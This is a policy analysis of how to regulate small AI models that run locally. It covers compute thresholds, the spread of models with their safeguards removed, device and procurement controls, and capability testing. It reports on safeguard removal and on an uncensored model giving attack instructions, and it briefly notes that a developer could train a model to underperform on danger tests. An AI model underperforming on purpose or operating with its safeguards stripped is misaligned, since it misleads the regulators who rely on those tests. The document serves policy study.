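Removing safeguards has since become easier. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 new models without safeguards on Hugging Face each month before November 2025, when a tool that automates the process came into use. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. In total, 10a Labs found 3,471 such models and 8,164 compressed copies. About 41% of the pages it identified were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a convenient size for laptops. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

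The numbers from 10a Labs are approximate because an AI model sorted the pages and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. The model classified 25% of the applications as openly malicious, such as tools for committing fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could have legitimate uses, and the largest group was general chatbots.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a host could affect much of the supply by acting against them. After the researchers collected their data, one of these accounts, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs reports that copies of these models remain available elsewhere, but does not say how many. Others can also easily take over the work, because anyone with the original parameters can compress them again.

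Removing safeguards works about as well on small models as on large ones, according to Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Some modified versions with 14 billion parameters complied with unsafe requests as often as versions with 70 billion, though their answers were not necessarily as useful. A law that requires developers to train safeguards into small models would therefore protect mainly people who don't modify them. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a more lasting measure, because removing the safeguards then gives users access to less of it.

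### Models built into phones and computers

A phone maker keeps much more control over a model that comes with the operating system. It can replace the model through an update, turn off a feature in one country, or remove the model. Similarly, Google's Chrome browser can download a small Gemini model and delete it if the computer runs low on storage.

Companies already use this control to limit features by region. Apple kept Apple Intelligence, which includes a model that runs on the phone, off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. This shows that a company can withhold a built-in model from an entire market, although the dispute was not about training compute. Phone makers also have local offices and sell through local shops, so they cannot easily ignore a regulator.

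The same model can be both built into a device and available to download. Google adapted Gemma 4 E2B for its Pixel phones and also published the parameters. If a regulator objected to the model, Google could remove it from the phones with an update, but it could not delete the copies people had downloaded. Someone who wanted to keep using it on a Pixel might be able to install one of those copies through an app.

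An update cannot reach a phone that stays offline, and some owners would refuse to install one that removed a feature they liked. Sokhansanj notes that people choose local models partly because no company can raise the price, change the terms or discontinue the service. Remote removal takes away part of that appeal, because a built-in model protects its owner from some of these problems only as long as the phone maker keeps it.

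### Sokhansanj's review of local AI and regulation

Sokhansanj argues that most AI policy tacitly assumes AI runs in data centers, where regulators can see it and an identifiable company can control it. Without monitoring personal computers, authorities cannot tell whether someone running a model at home is analyzing private medical records or making a fake video of a politician. Sokhansanj considers such monitoring impractical and a violation of individual rights.

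The review applies this argument to several kinds of rules:

- The EU AI Act relies on finding the people who develop and use AI. A local model that somebody outside the EU made from a high-risk system would probably be invisible to EU regulators.
- China requires companies to register certain algorithms and screen their output. Its internet controls can block a foreign chatbot, but a local model has to cross the border only once, possibly on a memory stick.
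- China and the EU require labels on AI-generated content. Someone running a local model can leave out the label, or use AI to strip it from an image.
- Licenses often forbid harmful uses. A company can cut off a customer who breaks the terms of its online service, but it cannot cut off a local copy. It may also be unable to sue for copyright infringement, because the law may not protect a model's parameters.
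- Voluntary safety commitments are hard enough to get from a few large companies, and a local model can have millions of users.

The argument is stronger for rules about use than for rules about training. The EU can require Liquid AI to document LFM2.5-1.2B without knowing who runs the model, because that duty falls on a known company. The review also covers the revoked US executive order, but the reports the order required from developers could have been useful even if nobody had monitored the models afterwards.

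Sokhansanj also ran a small, informal test on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The local models generally complied when asked to write false information about an election, while all but one of the commercial online services refused. When asked for violent political content, all the local models refused except a version of Qwen3-8B without safeguards, which gave instructions for attacks. The test used only a few requests, and the local models were different from the ones online, so it cannot show how much of the difference in responses came from running the models locally.

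Copyright law has a similar problem. Moody (2026) argues in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* that the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive was based on the assumption that people would share material through a few large platforms, which could filter it. Someone who generates images at home does not need such a platform until they want to share the results. The AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy, but this does not let anyone check what a local copy of a model produces.

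The review proposes six measures, most of them voluntary.

| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Content labels | Communities such as journalists and programmers would agree on ways to label AI-generated work |
| "Ethical runtime environments" | Users could run a model inside software that enforces limits they choose themselves |
| Shared oversight of open projects | Developers and researchers would watch public code and models for signs of danger |
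| Overlapping authorities | Governments, hosts, professions and standards bodies would each make rules in their own area |
| Community participation | People who build, use or are affected by AI would help to decide which uses are acceptable |
| Legal safe harbors | Developers and users who took reasonable precautions would get protection from some lawsuits |

A therapist could use an ethical runtime environment to block replies that might harm patients, and a parent could use one to set limits for a child. Users could also turn it off, so, like voluntary labels, it would help prevent accidental harm but would not stop anyone who wanted to cause harm.

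The safe harbor is the proposal most likely to influence developers. Sokhansanj worries that people who fear lawsuits will hide their work, which would leave regulators knowing even less. Protection in return for testing and documentation would give developers a reason to work openly. But lawmakers would have to decide which precautions are reasonable, and critics of a similar approach in cybersecurity say it mainly protects powerful companies. Sokhansanj presents all six ideas as a starting point and acknowledges having little evidence about how people misuse local models, because the misuse is hard to observe.

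### Limits in chips and operating systems

If nobody can recall the copies, a government might try to control the devices that run them. Barnett considers the case in which a catastrophically dangerous model already exists, and authorities would have to detect forbidden uses or verify that chips run only approved models, even in small clusters. Barnett expects this to be so difficult that preventing the training of such a model would be much easier.

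Barnett's proposals are about specialized AI chips, and Scher and colleagues reject monitoring of consumer computers. The closest idea for ordinary devices is Sokhansanj's runtime environment, which is optional. A mandatory version for phones and laptops would go further than any of these proposals, but it is worth examining because a government would have few other ways to stop people from running a released model.

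A manufacturer could design a chip to slow down when it appears to be running an AI model. But language models rely on the same kind of arithmetic as photo editing, video games and scientific software, so the manufacturer would need a way to infer what the arithmetic was for. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it designed its RTX 3060 gaming card to mine cryptocurrency at half speed. The company then accidentally released software that switched off the limit, and by 2022 miners could bypass it on most of the affected cards. Detecting a language model might be harder than detecting a well-known mining program, because developers keep changing how models work.

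An operating system could instead refuse to run any model that is not on an approved list. This would be easiest on iPhones, where Apple already controls which apps can run. On most computers, owners could avoid the check by installing a different operating system, such as Linux, whose code anyone can change. Millions of existing devices would not have the check at all. Every compressed or fine-tuned version of a model would also need its own approval, including the thousands of harmless ones.

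A third option is to let the device run any model but scan the requests and answers. The scanner would need access to some of the most private material on the device. Doctors and lawyers who use local models to avoid sending confidential information to anyone else would have to trust that the scanner did not report it. A scanner that made mistakes could also expose innocent people to investigation.

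Approved lists and scanners would both give whoever runs them power over what people may write with their own computers. Sokhansanj says political organizing and activist media benefit from local models because neither companies nor governments can watch or block their use. A government could use a list meant for dangerous models to ban models that produce criticism of it. Hugging Face's uneven treatment of Xi and Biden shows how disputed such decisions can be even when a private company makes them and users can go elsewhere.

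These objections would carry less weight if a small model could help somebody kill thousands of people. But device limits would be least effective in that case, because a determined attacker needs only one old computer without such limits.

### Procurement bans

A government can also decide which models it will pay for. Its suppliers, unlike private users, could lose a contract, so they have a strong reason to answer questions about their software. AP reported in June 2025 that some US federal agencies and several states had banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices. A bill introduced that month would have barred all federal agencies from using any AI controlled by foreign adversaries, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

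The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the most detailed recent case for such bans in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, published with the House's select committee on China on November 20. The committees spent seven months examining why US companies use these models. They found that the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that much of their use is hard to track.

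The committees compare the situation to carriers' use of network equipment from the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. A model could be even harder to remove, because somebody can download it once, change it, rename it and put it into another product, whose buyers may never learn where it came from.

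According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations. They include having the government systematically test Chinese models, bar them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and support American open-weight alternatives. The report also calls for an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

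Such a list depends on suppliers knowing and disclosing what they use. For example, the coding company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi model to build Composer 2, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. A rule would have to specify whether a product like this counts as Chinese. Airbnb said it ran a limited number of Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keeps its data away from Chinese servers but does not change how the models behave.

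A procurement ban would not stop private use. Kyle Chan, a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggested procurement bans as an option but called an outright ban on China's open models "ultimately impossible", as quoted on Slashdot. The committees report that an attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. Barring the banks from using DeepSeek would not have prevented this, because the ban would not have applied to the attacker.

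These bans also select models by country, not by training compute. They would treat a Chinese phone model with 1 billion parameters the same as a Chinese model a thousand times larger, and would not cover an equally capable American model. This may make sense if the concern is hidden behavior or dependence on China, but it is poorly suited to limiting what anyone could do with a capable local model.

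### How developers might respond to a low threshold

Regulators cannot recall a released model, so a compute threshold affects people who run models locally mainly through what developers decide to release. A developer could keep the parameters private and offer the model only as an online service. The developer could then monitor use and withdraw the model, but nobody else could run it on their own computer.

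The EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP gives developers little reason to keep their models private, because the basic duties apply to private models too. If anything, the open-source exemption encourages release. A rule that made developers liable for everything people did with released copies would discourage it. Commercial motives may matter more than either rule. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new licenses for Chinese models require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and China's government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

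Developers can also exclude a region. Meta's licenses for Llama 4 and the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 give no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. One of those Llama 3.2 models has 11 billion parameters, so it fits on a laptop. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, although its main dispute at the time was about privacy law. The exclusion discourages European businesses from using the models, since they risk lawsuits and could take on the provider's duties themselves, but hobbyists can still find copies online.

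A third response is to train a little less. To stay below 10^23 FLOP, Liquid AI would have had to train LFM2.5-1.2B on about 14 trillion tokens instead of 28 trillion. The Chinchilla equation, with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, gives a rough idea of the cost:

| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 28 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2.10 |
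| 14 trillion | 9.8 × 10^22 | 2.11 |

Halving the training data raises the predicted error by less than 1%, because a small model gains very little from its last few trillion tokens. The equation comes from models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, so the actual increase could be larger. Still, the calculation weakens the argument that developers would have to make a clearly worse model to evade a compute threshold. That argument is stronger for large models, which are usually not overtrained as heavily.

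Liquid AI trained past the European Commission's threshold, although the Commission had already published it. The company may have thought the duties too light to justify even a slightly worse model, or it may not have considered them at all. A ban or mandatory safety tests at the same threshold would give developers a much stronger incentive to stop at 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Regulators could reduce that incentive by keeping the threshold indicative, as the EU does.

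## Whether compute identifies harmful small models, and what else could

A lower compute threshold would reduce harm from local models only if harmful models tended to take more compute to train than harmless ones. This isn't the case for fraud or for fake voices and images, because models far below every threshold are already good enough for these uses. For catastrophic harms, such as help with a biological weapon, most of the measured evidence comes from models too large to run on an ordinary laptop.

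### Puri's study of small models

The most detailed case that small models are dangerous comes from *Small models, big threats*, by Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research organization. Puri looks at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which include most of the models that fit on a personal device.

Puri first measured how fast these models were improving, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking of models by their average score on six tests. Puri used the scores, sizes and creation dates of more than 5,000 models to work out how large a model had to be to reach a given score at each date. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. A score of 35% was respectable at the time, since the highest on the leaderboard was 52%.

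Puri then simulated four kinds of abuse to estimate how much computing each would take: online disinformation, email fraud against a company, phone fraud with cloned voices, and fake nude images for blackmail. The simulations matched the scale of real cases where possible. The disinformation campaign, for example, was about as large as a network of automated accounts that posted 65,000 messages about Brexit. Puri measured the work a chip did to produce each piece of text, sound or image, repeated the calculation with different assumptions, and widened the range of results tenfold in both directions to be cautious.

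A single Nvidia V100 (an old data-center chip) or a high-end Apple desktop could meet much of the resulting range of estimates. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest.

Puri also estimated the compute for five ordinary jobs in business and research and reported that each needed more than any of the campaigns. Puri therefore warns that limits strict enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt a lot of harmless work.

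### Problems with the comparison

Puri's own inputs don't support the claim about all five jobs. The table includes the two text-based campaigns, with compute calculated at two operations per parameter per token and without the extra tenfold margins.

| Job | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call center | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Checking a day of email for fraud at a company of 1,000 people | 10^14 to 10^15 |
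| Email fraud campaign | 10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Disinformation campaign | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Recognizing objects during four hours of automated driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation system | 10^18 to 10^19 |

The disinformation campaigns need at least as much compute as the first two ordinary jobs, and about as much as the driving and protein jobs. Only training the recommendation system clearly takes more. Puri's figure for checking email also contains a multiplication error. Correcting it would raise the figure to about 10^16 FLOP, about the same as the smallest disinformation campaign. The comparison still supports a weaker conclusion, that harmful and ordinary jobs take similar amounts of compute, so a compute limit could not separate them.

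Nearly all these figures are for running models, whereas the EU and California count the compute used to train them. Even the largest disinformation estimate is about 300,000 times smaller than the training compute of LFM2.5-1.2B. Puri discusses the EU's threshold together with US export controls, which restrict access to chips, but the comparison with ordinary jobs is mainly an argument against restricting chips. If the EU lowered its training threshold, a hospital or call center that only runs models would not have to do anything. Training the recommendation system would also take far less than 10^23 FLOP.

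The leaderboard data are also old. Hugging Face had retired the ranking by March 2025, according to a post on the site by burtenshaw, so the tenfold fall describes progress up to about then, although Puri's paper is from January 2026. In February 2025, Hugging Face found that its software was rejecting some correct mathematics answers because of their formatting. It rescored 3,751 entries, and some models moved more than 200 places, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. Puri found similar trends on each of the six tests separately, so this error probably does not explain the tenfold fall.

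The choice of statistic may matter more. For each score, Puri used the 25th percentile of size among the models that had reached it. If hobbyists uploaded many modified copies of small models, that percentile would drop even if nobody had made a better small model. The tenfold figure therefore partly reflects what people chose to submit.

The simulations also measure how much material a computer can produce and assume that the material would do harm. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models below 30 billion parameters could carry out these campaigns. As further evidence, Puri cites rising crime, including $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023. But reports of such crimes rarely identify the model used. The fraud that Puri used as a template cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015, years before language models could write convincing emails.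 AI may make this kind of crime cheaper, but the simulations can't show by how much.

### Measured evidence on small models

Experiments with a comparison group are more informative. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports how much conversations with different models changed people's political views, including some open models given extra training to make them more persuasive. For biology, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI ran in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The other rows come from studies that Puri cites.

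| Ability | Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political conversation | Llama 3.1 8B with persuasion training | GPT-4o, a much larger model | Effect rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching or beating GPT-4o |
| Political messages | Open models with 7 billion parameters | A human control group and larger models | More persuasive than the control group, about equal to many larger models |
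| Fake faces | Image model with under 1 billion parameters | Guessing, which would be right half the time | People identified the fakes about 60% of the time |
| Fake voices | Audio models, some with under 10 million parameters | Guessing | People detected the fakes about 60% of the time |
| Biology questions | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI's best closed model | 1.2 percentage points lower |

The persuasion results are the strongest evidence that a laptop model can match a much larger one at a harmful task. Larger models were still more persuasive on average, but the extra training made up for the difference. It is less clear how much this matters outside an experiment, where people can ignore a political message or close the chat.

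Puri also cites a study in which Claude 3.5, a closed model, wrote fraudulent emails that worked as well as those by human experts. Puri connects this to small models by pointing out that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters had overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. The votes also reflect what users like in ordinary chats, which may have little to do with how well a model writes fraudulent emails.

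In the clearest comparison for hacking, government testers in Britain and the United States tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large to run at home. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. A laptop model would probably do worse than Kimi K3, since long attacks require sustained work, which small models and slow hardware handle badly. Smaller tasks, such as writing a convincing message to steal a password, do not require such sustained work.

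The biology result does not show that a small model is dangerous either. gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, almost twice as much as an RTX 5090 has. The best models in the test scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, but answering questions is easier than doing the work in a laboratory. A better experiment would compare novices using the model with novices using only a search engine. Still, models that run on gaming computers have recently matched frontier benchmark scores within 6 to 12 months, so a home computer may already be able to run a model with a similar score.

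### Common harms and catastrophic ones

Fraud, harassment and propaganda cause damage through many cases, so a safeguard that stops half of them is worth having, and society can learn from the cases it misses. But the models involved can be tiny. An audio model with 10 million parameters would need more than 1,600 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover models that students train for homework.

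A single successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people, so governments might accept rules that affect many harmless models to catch one dangerous one. This is the best argument for a low threshold, but it depends on whether small models can give an attacker decisive help. There is much less evidence of that than of small models helping with fraud, and the attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

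Evidence of common harms is therefore of little use in judging catastrophic ones, and vice versa. Puri's simulations are about common harms, which a compute threshold can hardly reduce. They don't support the ban on training laptop models that Scher and colleagues propose because of catastrophic harms.

### Harmless models caught and harmful models missed

Any compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. The draft treaty would ban training a 12-billion-parameter laptop assistant on 15 trillion tokens, although nothing suggests that the model would be dangerous. The EU's lower threshold covers LFM2.5-1.2B, perhaps mistakenly, but this only requires Liquid AI to do some paperwork.

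MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model, is an example of the opposite error, because it had an obviously dangerous use that its training compute did not reveal. Researchers reversed its goal so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons, though a list of molecules is not itself a weapon. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* uses this case to show that small specialized models can be risky, and notes that some scientific models take so little compute that a threshold is impractical.

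A lower threshold for specialized models would help only a little. The revoked US executive order set one at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report in *Beyond FLOPs* that a US Treasury rule restricting investment in Chinese AI companies also has a lower limit for biological models. Regulators would have to check how much of the training data was biological, and a model like MegaSyn could still be below the limit.

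Harm can also come from an institution that trusts a simple program. The Dutch tax agency used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for benefits fraud, with dual nationality and income among its inputs. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) reports that the algorithm wrongly flagged many families, and that the debt collection that followed separated parents from children and drove some people to suicide. The algorithm needed so little computing that no compute threshold would have covered it. Defenders of thresholds would say that other laws should deal with such cases.

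### Hooker's critique and the replies

In the best-known objection to compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argued that better data and training methods were replacing compute, that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over another number. Hooker also argued that a fixed threshold would encourage developers to find ways around it.

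Hooker's main evidence was that small models repeatedly outscored large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outscored Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outscored BLOOM 176B. But these comparisons are of model size, and small models can take a lot of compute to train. Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Llama 3 8B, so that pair does show a model beating one trained with more compute. BLOOM was trained on fewer than 400 billion tokens and took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half as much as Llama 3 8B. A large model can lose to a small one simply because its developer trained it on too little data, and training compute reflects the amount of data as well as the model's size.

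Hooker proposed that the threshold adjust automatically each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, and that a risk index combine compute with several measures of performance. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI company that trains its own models and so had an interest in the outcome. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) made the same case to policymakers. It pointed out that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because the number is closely connected to the harm, as low birth weight is to poor health in babies.

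Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about thresholds, which they saw only as a first filter. They thought better measures, such as tested abilities or the number of users, become available too late for that purpose, and that most other rules for AI should not depend on compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* added that the most advanced language models had consistently been trained with the most compute, even if smaller models sometimes beat larger ones.

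According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The paper distinguishes rules that restrict a model from rules that only require information. If a developer has to register a harmless model by mistake, the damage is small.

These replies are convincing for the largest models but much less so for small ones. A filter works if a later test can correct its mistakes. The test can clear a harmless model that the threshold selected, but nobody tests the models it missed. Regulators could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but they would have far more models to test and would still miss models like MegaSyn. A low threshold makes sense for collecting information, as in the EU, but is a poor basis for a ban.

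### Reasoning for longer

Longer reasoning or repeated attempts can improve a model's answers without changing its training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb, which is equivalent to

C_eff = C × r^0.7

C is the model's training compute, r is how many times more compute it uses for each answer, and C_eff is the training compute of a model that would perform equally well without the extra compute per answer. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much compute per answer, C_eff is about 10^27 FLOP. A model below the EU's systemic-risk threshold could therefore perform like one above California's threshold.

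LFM2.5-1.2B produces a 500-token answer in about seven seconds on a phone. The formula gives the extra time LFM2.5-1.2B would need to match models trained with more compute.

| Training compute to match (FLOP) | Extra compute per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10 times | 1.2 minutes |
| 10^25 | 270 times | 32 minutes |
| 10^26 | 7,200 times | 14 hours |

A phone model would almost certainly fall short of this. Ord warns that many methods reach a point after which more reasoning does not help. The gains are largest for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and longer reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The research behind the exponent puts it between 0.5 and 1, so the 32 minutes could be anywhere from 6 minutes to 5 hours.

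Ord expects the cost of long reasoning to make open-weight models less useful and less dangerous, because users have to pay for the computation on every task. This cost hinders mass fraud, which needs thousands of quick replies. It matters less to someone who needs only a few very good answers and can leave a computer running overnight or rent a faster one.

A law could also count the compute used to run a model, but then the same file would be regulated only when used for long answers. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Many laptop models would exceed it, but phone models like LFM2.5-1.2B would not.

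### Alternatives to a compute threshold

The table applies six possible rules to five small models. The revenue rule uses the $500 million figure from the state laws but has no compute condition. The distilled model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens generated by a much larger model.

| Model | Training compute above 10^23 FLOP | Fails a danger test | Developer's revenue above $500 million | Harmful use | Compute above 10^23 with the teacher's included | More than 10 billion parameters |
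|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B as a phone assistant | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained by a stranger to persuade | Original only | If tested after retraining | Original only | If the campaign is illegal | Original only | No |
| Small voice-cloning model | No | Yes | Depends on the developer | If used for fraud | No | No |
| Drug-discovery model like MegaSyn | No | Yes, with a chemistry test | Depends on the developer | If used to make a weapon | Probably not | No |
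| Distilled phone model | No | Probably not | Depends on the developer | No | Yes | No |

Tests and rules on use are the best way to separate harmful cases from harmless ones, but they are also the hardest to apply to software that anyone can copy and run in private.

### Capability tests

The developer, a government institute or an outside company could run the tests. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no standard method, thorough testing is slow and expensive, and a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Developers also can't know before training whether a model will pass. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, the computing for LFM2.5-1.2B would have cost about $140,000, so expert testing could add a lot to the cost of a small model.

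A developer could evade the rule by training a model to do badly on the test, or by submitting the weakest of several versions. Someone else could add the dangerous ability later. More training raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from 6 points to 9, and a regulator who tested only the original would have missed the increase. To guard against this, testers can try to retrain a model for harm before deciding whether it is safe to release.

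They would still have to decide how much danger to accept. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and argues that these models need a different safety margin from closed ones.

A regulator could test the few most popular original small models each year and skip the thousands of modified copies. This would give some warning of new abilities at a manageable cost, but it would not control who uses the models.

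### Revenue and spending

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that laws should apply only to companies with high revenue. They wrote it for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit if those startups were exempt.

Appenzeller and Perault make a good case against counting what a developer spent on a model. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Meta's Llama 70B on text from a larger DeepSeek model. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but they estimate that the total would be close to $1 billion if it included all the related research at both companies. A regulator would have to choose between these figures, and a startup that builds on other companies' models would often have no way to find out what those companies had spent.

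Revenue is much easier to measure, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. Deciding where to set the limit is difficult. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Colorado proposal that sets it at $5 million and a Texas proposal that sets it at $100 billion. A company might also avoid the rule by releasing a model through a separate firm, unless the law counts affiliates' revenue together.

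A developer's revenue indicates whether it can afford a compliance department but is almost no help in identifying dangerous models. A revenue threshold would cover a large company's dictation software but not a voice-cloning model that a hobbyist releases for free. Revenue works better as an extra condition that protects small developers, which is how the state laws use it.

### Rules on use

Van der Geest, who works for the human rights organization ARTICLE 19, recommends judging an AI system by what it does to people. A small model that screens asylum applications would then face strict rules, while the same model in a recipe app would not. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a similar approach in a 2024 Colorado law. It covers AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

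The organization that uses the model usually has to assess the risks and keep records, which regulators or courts can check. The businesses and public agencies that expect to benefit from the model therefore pay for compliance. Some will try to avoid these duties by claiming that a human made the decision and the model only gave advice.

This is the best fit for harms like the Dutch benefits scandal, because the tax agency was easy to identify and could not move abroad. It does much less about a criminal with a laptop. Fraud is already illegal, and a rule against using AI for it would not help the police find out who made a fake phone call.

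### Counting the teacher's compute

Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a developer could use distillation to stay below a threshold. New York dropped its clause on distilled models, but Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that an Arizona bill contains similar wording.

The student's developer would have to do the calculation, which is simple if the teacher's training compute is public. Many companies keep it secret, and then the developer would have to guess. A dishonest developer could deny using a teacher, or collect the teacher's answers from public websites where other people had posted them. Even honest developers would have trouble with the calculation, because web pages now include so much AI-generated text that almost any new model has learned something from a larger one.

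The rule would also make small students seem more capable than they are. It could put a phone model in the EU's highest tier even if the model could do little more than summarize emails. A regulator could instead treat a powerful teacher as a reason to test the student.

### Exemptions by size

A law could exempt all models below a certain number of parameters. Anyone can read this number from the model's file, so it is easy to check. An exemption below 10 billion parameters would free the developers of phone models from the EU's paperwork and would keep small models exempt even if the compute threshold were lowered.

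It would also exempt every harmful model in the table. Each year the exemption would cover more capable models, as developers fit more ability into the same number of parameters. If Puri's tenfold fall continued, a model just under the limit could do next year what takes 100 billion parameters today. A developer could also stay under the limit by splitting a system into several small models that work together.

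Size limits can also go out of date by covering too many models. Appenzeller and Perault recall that in 2023 the campaign group PauseAI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters. That limit would now cover LFM2.5-1.2B and most other commercial language models.

### Defenses in society

The last option is to make attacks less likely to succeed, whichever model the attacker uses. Banks could delay unusual transfers, companies could confirm payment requests by phone, and software makers could use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. To guard against biological and chemical weapons, governments could control the materials and equipment that an attacker would still need after getting advice from a model.

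In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. In the long run, who has the models matters less than whether people can use them to cause harm. This applies especially to local models, since defenses also work against copies downloaded years ago.

This doesn't require anyone to measure a model's compute or abilities. Banks, hospitals and software companies can track losses and successful attacks, but they learn from these only after someone has been harmed. Potential victims and taxpayers bear the costs instead of AI developers, and the costs never end, because attackers look for whichever bank or company has the weakest protection. Puri doubts that small organizations have the money and staff to keep up.

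Defense is hardest in biology, where a cure may come too late. Controls on laboratory materials are therefore most valuable before an attack. A government could start with them now, without deciding how many FLOP make a model dangerous.
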